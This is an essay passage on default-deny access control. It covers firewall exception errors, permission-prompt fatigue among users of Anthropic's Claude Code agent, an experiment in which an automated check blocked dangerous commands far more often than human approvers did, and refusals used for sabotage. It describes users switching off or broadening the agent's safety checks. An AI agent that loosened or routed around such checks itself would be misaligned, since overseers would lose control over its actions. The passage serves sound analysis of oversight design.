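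This weakens Saltzer and Schroeder's argument from mistakes. A wrongful refusal is easy to notice, but a hurried repair can grant too much access, which is not easy to notice. *Multiview*, a paper on diagnosing such refusals, warns that people may notice the excess access only after somebody exploits it. Its software suggests several repairs, each granting as little access as it can. Exceptions also make the list longer, and Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, found more errors in more complex firewall rule sets.

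Asking a person about each unmatched action avoids a flat refusal but has similar problems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 97% of permission requests. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

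Most of the approved requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the rate fell to about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for the automated check, but the gap is very large. The check also ignores users' broadest exceptions while it is on. When it blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job, so a refusal disrupts the work less and the user has less reason to turn the check off.

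An attacker may also want to trigger a refusal. Saltzer and Schroeder count preventing authorised use as a security violation, alongside reading or changing data without permission. If a controller stops a furnace's cooling pump whenever a reading matches no rule, a saboteur could wreck the furnace by shaking the pump's casing.
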